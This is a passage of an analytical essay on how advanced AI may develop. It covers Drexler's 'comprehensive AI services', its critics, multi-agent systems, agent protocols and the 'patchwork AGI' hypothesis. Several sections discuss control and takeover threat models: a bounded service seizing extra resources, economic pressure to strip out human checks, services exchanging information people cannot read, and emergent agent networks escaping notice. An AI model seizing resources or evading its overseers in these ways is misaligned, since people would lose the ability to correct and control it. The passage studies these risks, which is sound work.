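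### Models the public has not seen

All of these lags start from the day a closed model became public. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 running internally three months before its release, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro the day it was ready, the true gap on 3 December was six months instead of three. If both companies hold their models back for the same length of time, the measured gap is about right.

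Outsiders see only part of this delay. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone else 13 days later. According to the newsletter *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, OpenAI showed off GPT-6 Astra's mathematical results for weeks before releasing it, explaining that the model's skill at hacking called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic instead limits who can use its strongest systems. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it kept Mythos 5.2, a twin with fewer safeguards, for groups it had vetted. Some customers may therefore never get the full abilities of a model whose score is public. These cases suggest delays of weeks rather than years, but they don't include models that a company has never announced.

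Scores also leave out computing power. If two companies have equally capable models, the one with ten times as many chips still has a large advantage, because it can run ten times as many copies or let each copy work on a problem for much longer. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few can run a million copies. The Bloomberg analysts describe American companies as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips and Chinese ones as making do with less, so the two countries may differ more in what they can do with their models than in the models themselves.

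A lead could also compound. RAND, the American research institute, calls this a "decisive economic advantage". In its economic model, a country or bloc with better AI uses it more widely, earns more, and reinvests in AI and the infrastructure around it, until those behind can no longer catch up through markets or policy. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article on the same model, concludes that a leader may not need the best AI if it is ahead in deployment and infrastructure. The model has only two blocs, with no alliances or third parties, and is not meant as a forecast. But it does show how the scores of the best AI systems could converge while the gap in power grew. The companies' use of AI in their own research might widen the gap between their systems as well.

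### A few leaders, close together

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead within a few months of one another, and a handful of mostly Chinese developers follow a few months behind. Neither side in 2008 described a market like this, which economists would call an oligopoly. Bostrom's lone project could stop improving its public products and work in secret without losing anything it needed, but an AI company that did so would soon lose customers to a rival with an equally good model, and would then lack the money to buy its next round of chips.

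Today's AI industry does not match Hanson's broad economy either. Thousands of firms use AI, and some that serve open models are very large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. But most firms that use AI build on models they did not train, and very few could train a leading one, so many customers and agents depend on a small number of designs.

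A small group of companies can also become a single power without any one of them outgrowing the others. Three companies can reach an agreement far more easily than three thousand. All three leaders also answer to the US government, and Bostrom thought a state would probably try to take control of a project on its soil if it believed the project was close to a takeoff. The US government would then hold the companies' combined lead over the best Chinese models, which is several times longer than their leads over one another.

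As in Bostrom's argument, how much protection the rivalry gives depends on how fast the transition goes. If capability rises a thousandfold over ten years, a company eight days ahead is never more than about 1.5% more capable than its closest rival. If the same rise takes six weeks, the company is almost four times as capable.

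## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Each leading AI company could be building one general agent or many limited systems that together can do almost anything. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected the limited systems. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. From 2016 to 2018, he shared his ideas with AI safety researchers in a series of online documents, which he then published together as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report of about 200 pages.

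Drexler thought safety researchers were concentrating too much on the idea of advanced AI as a powerful agent with its own goals, when real AI was arriving as a growing set of capabilities that people applied to particular tasks. He therefore started from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform.

Drexler used "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A typical service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. "Comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, is his name for a collection of services wide enough to cover almost any task, including developing new services.

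### Automating AI research one task at a time

Drexler's argument begins with the assumption that AI will let people gradually automate every human task. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do themselves, so AI would eventually let people automate all of AI research. Drexler thought few people would dispute this, although it has large consequences.

AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, designing chips, testing products and talking to customers. None of them requires a worker who can do everything. By 2017 researchers had automated a few. Some programs looked for the best settings for a training run, and others used reinforcement learning to discover new network designs. People still had to decide what these programs should search through, and Drexler expected research to depend on human insight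 for some time. But automation can speed up research long before the automation is complete, because researchers can test their ideas faster and combine them more easily. Drexler quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on how several slightly new ideas can have a large effect when they work well together.

The deduction does not establish whether full automation of research would come before a general reasoner. The last parts of research to be automated may be those that need broad judgement, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. If only a general reasoner can do them, it will exist before research is fully automated, and it could then replace many of the narrower services. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who discussed the report online when it came out, raised this possibility about services that must judge the effects of new technologies.

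In Drexler's account, general capability comes from automating the development of services. When a customer asks for something that no existing system does, one service interprets the request and asks for clarification, and others propose a design, build the new system and test it. Others monitor it in use and collect feedback for the next version. Rival services look for faults, and models that predict human approval help rule out designs that people would object to. Together, the services can acquire any new skill, which Drexler regarded as general intelligence, even though no single service can do everything.

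Drexler distinguished learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Learning and performing go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer changes. A collection of services can therefore gain a skill by building a new system that has it, without modifying itself.

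Drexler's example of this kind of learning was the self-driving car. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A company that pools the records of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as it would from one car. It can then train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. An event that a single car would encounter once in 10,000 years would happen about 100 times a year in a fleet of a million, so a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete.

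### A translator that only translates

Drexler's main example of a service was language translation. The system receives a text, translates it, and is finished. To do this extremely well, it might need deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering. But if developers optimise it for quality and low cost, it will use its computing power only to apply that knowledge to the text. Acquiring more computers or protecting itself from being switched off would not improve the translation, so training does not encourage either. Drexler applied the same reasoning to the systems that develop better translators, because that task also has a definite end.

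In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) put the idea as a question: what if future AI is much like current AI, only better? He too used translation software as his example.

Drexler drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bostrom used the thesis to warn that a superintelligent machine need not share human values, but Drexler pointed out that such a machine could equally well have a small goal that it completes in a few seconds. Bostrom had also argued that agents with very different goals would all seek survival and resources, because these help with nearly any goal. Drexler replied that they help only with goals that are broad and long-lasting.

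Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers who commented on the report in 2019, tested this reasoning. Ngo asked what a service would do if it discovered that it could seize far more resources for its bounded task, since a service that would seize them seemed unsafe. Shah agreed that it would seize them, but hoped that any service's task would end before it had time to seize resources and make good use of them. That is much more reassuring for a translator that works for a few seconds than for a service that manages the construction of a factory over three years.

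### An explosion without a self-improving machine

Drexler accepted I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but, unlike Yudkowsky, thought it would happen across many AI services rather than within one system. One service might discover a better training method, another might use it to build a better programming tool, and a third might use that tool to design chips. The technology would improve itself without any system rewriting its own code. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, k could be above 1 for the research process as a whole.

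Drexler also thought that developing separate services would be an easier route to advanced AI than building a single agent. A designer who puts all the machinery of AI research inside one agent must still build the same machinery, and must also make it work as a tightly integrated unit that can act independently. Because research requires neither tight integration nor independent action, Drexler expected powerful services to arrive before powerful general agents.

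Drexler expected much more from AI research itself than Hanson did. Hanson doubted that feedback in software development would cause the next great jump in growth, while Drexler thought this feedback was already under way and wrote that the resulting pace of development "has no obvious limits". He worried that people who considered self-improving agents far-fetched had become complacent about superintelligence, which he thought could be developed without such agents.

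Drexler accepted that people would build agents. Customers would want systems that plan and act in the world, and AI development services could supply them. But he saw agents as one product of AI development, a process that could run without an agent in charge.

*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who compares Drexler's AI services proposal to his earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler was once associated with nanomachines that copy themselves, but later proposed making things atom by atom in factories that do not. McCluskey sees a similar change in the AI proposal, which describes how AI could improve without systems that improve themselves.

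### Forecast and advice

Drexler meant CAIS both as a description of AI development and as a recommendation. He argued that AI already advances through increasingly automated research, that its products already perform particular tasks, and that both trends can continue up to superintelligence without a sudden break. He recommended that developers deliberately keep to this pattern because it offers better ways to control AI. They can limit the information each service receives, monitor communication between services, and have some services criticise the proposals of others. Drexler considered it fortunate that his recommendation matched the way AI was already developing, since developers are more likely to adopt safety measures that do not slow them down.

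CAIS both forecasts that AI will develop as a range of services and recommends that it should, which is useful for policy but makes the forecast harder to judge. If a company builds a dangerous general agent, a supporter of CAIS can say that the company ignored the advice. That defends the recommendation but not the forecast, which includes the claim that developers will have little to gain from departing from this model. Every serious developer who departs from it is evidence against that claim.

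One of several testable predictions from Drexler's description is that systems with broad abilities will consist of many components, each trained for its own task. A car that holds a conversation, for example, would have separate parts for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what the passenger means. Drexler doubted that anyone could train a single network end to end to converse, drive and do AI research. He asked what inputs and measure of success such training could use, and noted that networks had trouble transferring what they learned even between similar video games.

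Drexler also predicted that self-modifying general agents would add little value, because a customer who can already order any new service has no obvious use for an unstable system that keeps rewriting itself. People should therefore have little temptation to build such an agent, even though advanced services would make building one easier.

Drexler agreed that competition would push people to let AI make tactical decisions where reaction time is critical, such as on battlefields and in markets. He expected them to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because the stakes are higher and speed matters less, which leaves time to evaluate advice. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and senior people will probably want to keep their authority. This prediction is about human institutions, so it could be wrong even if every technical claim in the report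 were correct.

### The risks he conceded

Drexler wrote that the AI-services model "brings ample risks". Comprehensive services would include everything needed to build the dangerous agents that other researchers feared. Criminals and hostile states could also use the services. Even legitimate uses could disrupt jobs, privacy and military security, and companies could sell enjoyable but harmful products, such as more addictive games. Because research would speed up, Drexler expected these familiar dangers to arrive sooner than most people thought. Alexander also saw malicious misuse as a remaining concern.

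Drexler was less sure about what happens when many services interact. A group of them might behave like an agent without being designed to, and he saw no sharp line between agents and other systems. Partly for this reason, he recommended that researchers continue to study agents. He saw an especially difficult problem in people deliberately building adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

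Drexler proposed preparing for rogue agents before they appeared. If superintelligent services come first, governments and companies can use them to build strong security. Wei Dai questioned whether there would be time to do this, because somebody could use the services to design a general agent as soon as they were good enough, and the agent might arrive almost at the same time as the defences. Dai also thought dangerous services might come before protective ones, because a narrow technical problem-solver can help to make a weapon, while anticipating the weapon's effects on society requires broad judgement. In the report, Drexler explains why services could come first, but not why the gap should be long enough to prepare a defence.

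### Why a tool becomes an agent

Gwern Branwen had argued against a similar proposal before Drexler's report appeared. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to a driver who is free to ignore it. Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only gives advice will lose to AI that acts, for economic reasons and because acting makes a system more intelligent.

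The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole. If human supervision takes half the time of each decision a trading program makes, improving the program can at most double the speed of the decision. Supervision also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of human checking. Removing the check saves a tenth of the time. If AI later does the other nine hours of work in six minutes, removing the check makes the job eleven times faster.

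Branwen uses chess to show how the human role can shrink. When players first teamed up with chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partner chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Eventually, the main job left for people was preparing the openings.

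The argument about intelligence is that learning itself involves decisions. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each problem and which experiment to run next. For instance, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Branwen adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by only giving an answer, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should perform at least as well.

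Much of this is compatible with CAIS. Branwen counts even a network's choice of which part of a sentence to focus on as an "action". A translation service can make thousands of such choices and still stop at the end of the text. Shah pointed out that separate services could also improve how other services think. The argument about intelligence therefore supports letting AI make decisions while it works, but not giving it an open-ended goal. The economic argument is a greater problem for Drexler, because it concerns the human approval that he expected people to keep. His answer, that strategic decisions rarely have to be made in seconds, becomes weaker if AI greatly speeds up everything else in a company or an army.

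### Tasks that do not come apart

After several conversations with Drexler, Ngo (2019) agreed with part of the forecast in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He expected AI services to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything. For example, networks might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without learning to reason in general.

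His main objection was that it is hard to ensure that very powerful individual services are safe, but also hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that difficult work divides neatly among separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays. He thought a large AI system might well have internal parts, but he expected parts that develop freely in training to outperform those whose roles people specify or understand. He added that if any useful internal part counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and calling the parts services does not make the system safer.

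Like Yudkowsky in 2008, he thought that many kinds of work require the same mental abilities. It would be cheaper to build those abilities once, and cheaper still if the system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. The resulting system would closely resemble the general AI that Drexler thought nobody would need.

Shah came to a similar conclusion from the recent history of AI. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had replaced hand-designed parts with single networks trained end to end, and performance had risen sharply. Shah predicted, in a forecast Hanson quotes, that services would come first because they need less computing power, but that a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

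Drexler replied to Shah by email that unified agents seem simpler and more efficient only because people imagine the machinery hidden inside a box. Whatever connects the skills inside an agent could also connect separate services. The services could exchange information in forms that people cannot read, and developers could train services together if those services often worked together. He also expected few useful connections between fields as distant as organic chemistry, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek. A separate component could serve many systems, which would make those systems more flexible.

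Shah suspected that knowledge seems to fall into separate fields mainly because human minds are limited. Academics who work in two fields often carry over ideas that specialists in either had missed. He accepted that a modular system would probably cope better with unfamiliar situations, but he still expected an integrated system to do better on any particular task, given enough data and computing power. He also noted that as services become more closely integrated, people find it harder to tell what information each one has or to notice when one misbehaves, so the safeguards that Drexler recommended stop working.

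The exchange separated the claim that an AI system is integrated and opaque from the claim that it pursues long-term goals. Critics had often treated these as one claim, but either can be true without the other. Shah thought it plausible that integrated systems would stay specialised in bounded tasks and would not plan far ahead. Language models have supported Shah on the first claim, because a single network handles both chemistry and Greek. They do not settle the second, because the same network can answer one question and stop, or work towards a distant goal if somebody sets it one.

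### The chief executive and the overseer

Even if Drexler was right that the first superintelligence would be a system of services, Ngo expected that system to become more like an agent. If a company's chief executive cannot improve on the strategy that one AI suggests, or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company's AI services might then merge into a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

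Shah expected people to keep control of important decisions for longer. A human executive could leave nearly all the thinking to AI advisers and only check that their advice made sense, which would take little time. Ngo replied that the AI would then do the work of today's chief executives, while the human would act like a board of directors. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for Drexler's prediction because a board can dismiss an executive but usually sees only what the executive chooses to report.

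Some service must also decide how to combine the others. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complicated long-term plans, so unlike a translator, it would be neither narrow nor short-sighted. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case the disagreement again depends on how well tasks can be divided.

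Drexler wanted people, with help from AI, to break large projects into narrower goals whose effects they could check. McCluskey thought that in the search for a cancer cure, this checking might cause a delay of hours or of months compared with a general agent that worked alone. He was not sure that the delay would tempt anyone to use the agent, but he found the example unsettling. A delay of months would mean many more deaths, and people might accept considerable risk to avoid it.

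Ngo also believed that unified agents would eventually overtake services, even if services came first, and that safety researchers should therefore concentrate on agents. He gave the example that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths lowers it by only 4.5. The comparison depends on agents being the much larger risk and on researchers being able to reduce that risk. Shah thought it equally reasonable to work on services if they came first, and to use them to prevent or control the agents.

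### How large a service becomes

Hanson welcomed the report as similar to his own position. He had long argued that innovation rarely comes in big lumps, and Drexler argued the same about tasks, so AI can consist of many separate services. Hanson understood the critics to believe that efficiency would create very large services, each broad enough to be dangerous.

Hanson compared this belief with the prediction of Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Economists study the limits of firm size under the heading "make or buy". A firm does well to make something itself if it must coordinate the work closely with its main decisions or cannot easily write a contract for it. Otherwise it usually does better to buy from a specialist. Hanson wrote that, because of these effects, most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

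He thought anyone who feared very large AI services should first remove other causes of large technology firms, such as incentives to pool patents, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them. He also criticised the AI safety community for treating the history of software and business as irrelevant. Machine learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but they still had a lot, and he expected much larger systems to need more.

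The make-or-buy comparison is useful, but it does not clearly support Hanson's view. General models reduce the need for coordination because one system can handle a whole job without anyone having to describe the parts in a contract. Training costs also favour size, since a company pays once to train a leading model and can then copy it cheaply.

Drexler's argument about pooled learning also suggests that one company could pull ahead. If a company with a million cars learns faster than one with ten thousand, it can offer a better product, sell more cars and learn faster still. Drexler did not claim that services would belong to many owners. He considered automated research compatible with both centralised and decentralised development, and accepted that accelerating progress could strongly centralise capabilities and that AI could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage. CAIS therefore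 contradicts Yudkowsky's picture of a single self-improving machine but is compatible with his expectation of a single winner.

### Drexler's revisions in 2023

The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI described its language model GPT-2. In 2023 Drexler reviewed most of it section by section. He thought his abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected, and he revised several of its underlying claims.

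| Claim in 2019 | Drexler's comment in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | One general technology can provide many services, and developers can adapt it to each |
| General agents are more complex to build than services | Language models weaken this argument significantly, but not decisively |
| General agents offer no compelling value | Services have reduced their value, but people will probably build them, and it may be easier than he had thought |
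| Machine learning can predict what people approve of | This has happened |
| Services bring ample risks | The risks are now more concrete and urgent |

Drexler summarised the first change as "Generality facilitates specialization." A company can adapt a model with broad knowledge to medical questions or programming through further training or instructions alone. In 2019 he had expected developers to create general systems by combining narrow ones, but they have more often started with a general model and specialised it.

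Language models supported Drexler's distinction between knowing and wanting, because they learned a lot about the world by predicting text, without acting or pursuing goals in it. Drexler found this less comforting than it sounds, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent if somebody prompts it to. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

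Drexler held to his recommendation, saying he knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than an organisation of task-focused ones. He attributed the interest in building one to intellectual habit, institutional inertia and bragging rights. This overlooks an economic reason Ngo had given, that developers save by building shared abilities once. The success of general models had strengthened that reason by 2023. A general model provides most of what a developer needs to make a general agent with long-term goals, though it is not necessarily such an agent itself.

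### Could anything refute it?

Ngo complained in 2019 that Drexler replaced a fuzzy idea of general AI with a fuzzy idea of a service. Wei Dai thought "service" was vaguer than "general AI" because it ranges from a simple image classifier to a strategic planner, which is hard to tell apart from a general agent.

Drexler's 2023 revisions make this complaint more serious. When a single network proved able to translate, write programs and answer medical questions, he counted each use as a separate service. On that reading, even a fully general system would fit the model, because people will always use it for particular tasks. The claim that general intelligence will take the form of services then amounts to little more than a prediction that people will use AI.

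The original prediction about components was much more informative, but it has mostly failed. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* observes that the same few leading models are the best at nearly everything AI can do well, and that specialised models do little of the work. Products still combine the leading models with search engines and other software, but their general ability does not come from the components in the way Drexler described.

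Other parts of the report could still prove wrong. Drexler acknowledged that an autonomous system might serve no client, and such a system would not be a service even by his broad definition. His separation of learning from competence would fail if AI systems that learned continuously from their own work outperformed those that companies train centrally and release in fixed versions. His account of the intelligence explosion would fail if one system that redesigned itself improved faster than a research process involving many tools and people. So far, companies have kept releasing fixed versions, and AI contributes to research mainly inside organisations that people run.

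The prediction about strategic decisions is the hardest to test, and it comes from the part of the report that Drexler left out of his 2023 review. A minister or chief executive who approves every AI recommendation still holds formal authority, so counting who signs the decisions would always appear to confirm the prediction. Better evidence would be how often these people reject the AI's advice, and whether the results are better or worse when they do.

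## Agent networks and markets in 2025 and 2026

Software companies now sell systems in which several AI agents divide up a job, and some businesses use agents to deal with customers and suppliers. This looks much like the world of services that Drexler described in 2019. But the term "agent network" covers two very different arrangements. In the first, agents that belong to different owners trade services, which makes the network an economy in Hanson's sense. In the second, a company runs many copies of one model and gives each copy part of the company's work, which is closer to one very large worker than to an economy. Most of the best-documented systems so far are of the second kind.

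### One report, four agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how four agents might share the work when an investor asks for a financial report on a company. Agent A plans the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

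The agents need a common way to reach tools and one another. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI systems to tools and data. If B needs filings from a database, the database's owner can run an MCP server, a program that sends B a list of the available tools and the inputs each one needs. B's model chooses a tool, its software sends the request, and the server returns the filings. Connecting 20 kinds of agent to 50 databases could take 1,000 pieces of software without a shared protocol, but only 70 with one, because each kind of agent and each database needs only its own connection.

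Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Another company that runs agent C can publish an "agent card" listing what C can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Agent A sends C the filings as a task. C can report that it is still working, ask for missing information or return the finished figures. A never sees C's instructions, memory or tools, so C's owner can sell the service without revealing how it works. Neither protocol checks that the figures are right, so A must check them or trust C.

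The division between the two protocols has become less clear. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that MCP servers could also run tasks and supply "skills", which are packages of instructions for a particular kind of work. This lets one company give another company's agent some of its know-how as text. Yudkowsky had expected this sort of exchange to be very difficult for AIs.

A company that owns all four agents doesn't need A2A. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the main agent can hand a job to a "subagent" that works independently and returns its results. Separate sessions can message one another, and one session can start and supervise a team. The subagents' requests count towards the same customer's usage limits. In terms of Hanson's question of whether a firm should make something or buy it, the customer has chosen to make it.

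### Who owns the standards

A single AI company no longer owns either protocol. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation that December. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it within the Linux Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Hanson had predicted that commercial developers would work hard to match one another's standards, and these direct rivals did so within about a year. However, the foundation's funders include the main sellers of models and cloud computing, who can still influence how the standards develop.

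When Anthropic handed over control of MCP, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. More than 100 companies had declared support for A2A by June 2025, though doing so took almost no effort.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a survey in which 35% of businesses had adopted AI agents and another 44% planned to. Ruan works for a foundation that promotes its own blockchain system for agents. A business can count as an adopter after one small trial, and neither figure measures how often one company's agent hires another's, which would be the best evidence of an agent economy.

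### When a team beats one agent

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, is one of the most detailed accounts of a working team of agents. It describes the Research feature of the company's Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the search and saves its plan separately, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens of working memory. The lead agent then starts several subagents, which search the web in parallel and report their findings. If the results have gaps, it can start more. A final agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

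In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic used a language model to grade the answers.

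The improvement took nearly four times as much computation. Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams used about fifteen times as many. On a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem, so its comparison doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with as many tokens as a team.

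Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the benefit of teamwork from that of extra computation. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total limit on reasoning steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

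They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated until they agreed. A hybrid team had a lead agent, but the other agents could also talk among themselves. The last column shows how the teams compared with the single agent, from worst to best.

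| Task | Single agent's success rate | Teams' relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Operating a computer by text commands | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

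Financial analysis gained most because its parts are largely independent. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a lead agent combining their findings.

In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and finished. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Messages between the agents used up effort that the single agent had spent on the task.

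Averaged over all six tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. That average depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose, so the range is more useful. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance when a single agent could already succeed more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide, since one kind of team improved on a single agent's success rate of 62.9% at office work. Their full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases.

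Coordination took extra computation, even in teams that did well. The increase ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for hybrid teams. By one measure, mistakes wasted about 17 times as much work in teams of independent agents as in single agents, and about four times as much when a lead agent checked the results. The effect on final answers was much smaller, with teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

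These experiments used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the 45% rule holds for stronger models, each new generation will make teams less useful for the tasks in the table. Teams would then be worth using mainly on harder problems that a single agent still usually fails.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) also found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that teams of agents often brought little improvement on popular tests. They collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and studied 150 closely to identify 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

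*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures of the last two kinds in agents estimating probabilities. In one case, the agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, each agent passed its work to the next, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Human committees make similar mistakes, but a company can set up committees of agents much faster and in much larger numbers.

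The best size for a team depends on the work. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a related pattern in agents that build applications. Token use per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the effort. Total token use grew throughout, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall even though teams of about eight used the fewest per agent.

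Companies that sell agents have become more cautious about teams of agents. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple questions, according to the company's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In a January 2026 guide, Anthropic described developers who had spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. The Korean blogger panicdev (2026), in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, calls this a warning against over-engineering. According to the same guide, multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent, Coleman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents could improve quality as well as reduce cost and delay. Anthropic earns money from every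 token, so it has little reason to exaggerate the case for using fewer tokens.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general intelligence might nevertheless first appear in such networks. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, no single agent can do this at first, but a network of agents with complementary skills can. They describe this form of AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

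Tomašev and colleagues credit Drexler's comprehensive AI services as a forerunner of patchwork AGI. But Drexler imagined services that people or other services would develop on purpose. A patchwork AGI could also form without anyone intending it, as companies connect agents they built for other reasons. Tomašev and colleagues consider this dangerous because people might not notice that it had happened.

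The change might be gradual, as agents added skills to the network, or sudden, if somebody introduced a much better program for assigning tasks to agents. The new program would only have to combine skills that already existed. This is a version of Yudkowsky's overhang in which the unused resource is other agents' abilities instead of computing power.

The main economic argument for a broad economy of AI agents is cost. The most capable model is far too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Demand would therefore support many specialised agents, along with programs that send each job to a suitable one. The most useful progress might then come from managing this variety well rather than building one model that can do everything.

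The argument explains why people use cheap models, but it doesn't follow that those models must be specialists or have different owners. Anthropic sells four general models of different sizes, and its Research feature combined two of the company's own models. Coordination also uses up some of the savings. If a cheap model costs a tenth as much per token as the best one, a team of cheap agents costs half as much when it needs five times as many tokens, but 50% more when it needs fifteen times as many.

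A better reason to expect many specialists is that agents differ in what they can access. Tomašev and colleagues mention differences in tools and in "scaffolding", the software around a model that guides its work. Two agents can run on the same model while only one has permission to read a hospital's records or use a bank's payment system. A stronger model cannot remove this difference, because the hospital and the bank decide who gets access. This kind of specialisation could therefore last even if one general model became the best at every mental task.

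Tomašev and colleagues also expect groups of agents to coordinate better than groups of people. Agents can exchange information very quickly, and a lead agent could deal with every member directly instead of going through layers of managers. Coordination is easier still if all the members are copies of one base model, because their aims are less likely to conflict. But copies add fewer complementary skills, so a group of them is less like a patchwork.

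How soon a patchwork AGI might appear would depend partly on how easily businesses can connect agents. Companies had to reorganise before they got much from electricity or computers, and measured productivity sometimes fell first. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but it might grow faster than the rules and safeguards around it if shared protocols reduce the cost to almost nothing.

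People could be part of the patchwork too. Almost any AI system can appear general if a person fills in whatever it lacks, so Tomašev and colleagues require that the agents choose the goals and coordinate the work, while people contribute only narrow expertise or physical labour. A company of human employees managed entirely by agents would meet this weaker definition.

### A thousand agents and one proof

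Tomašev and colleagues would call a network a patchwork AGI if it regularly solved problems none of its members could solve alone, and did so in enough fields to count as general. The strongest candidate so far for meeting the first condition comes from mathematics.

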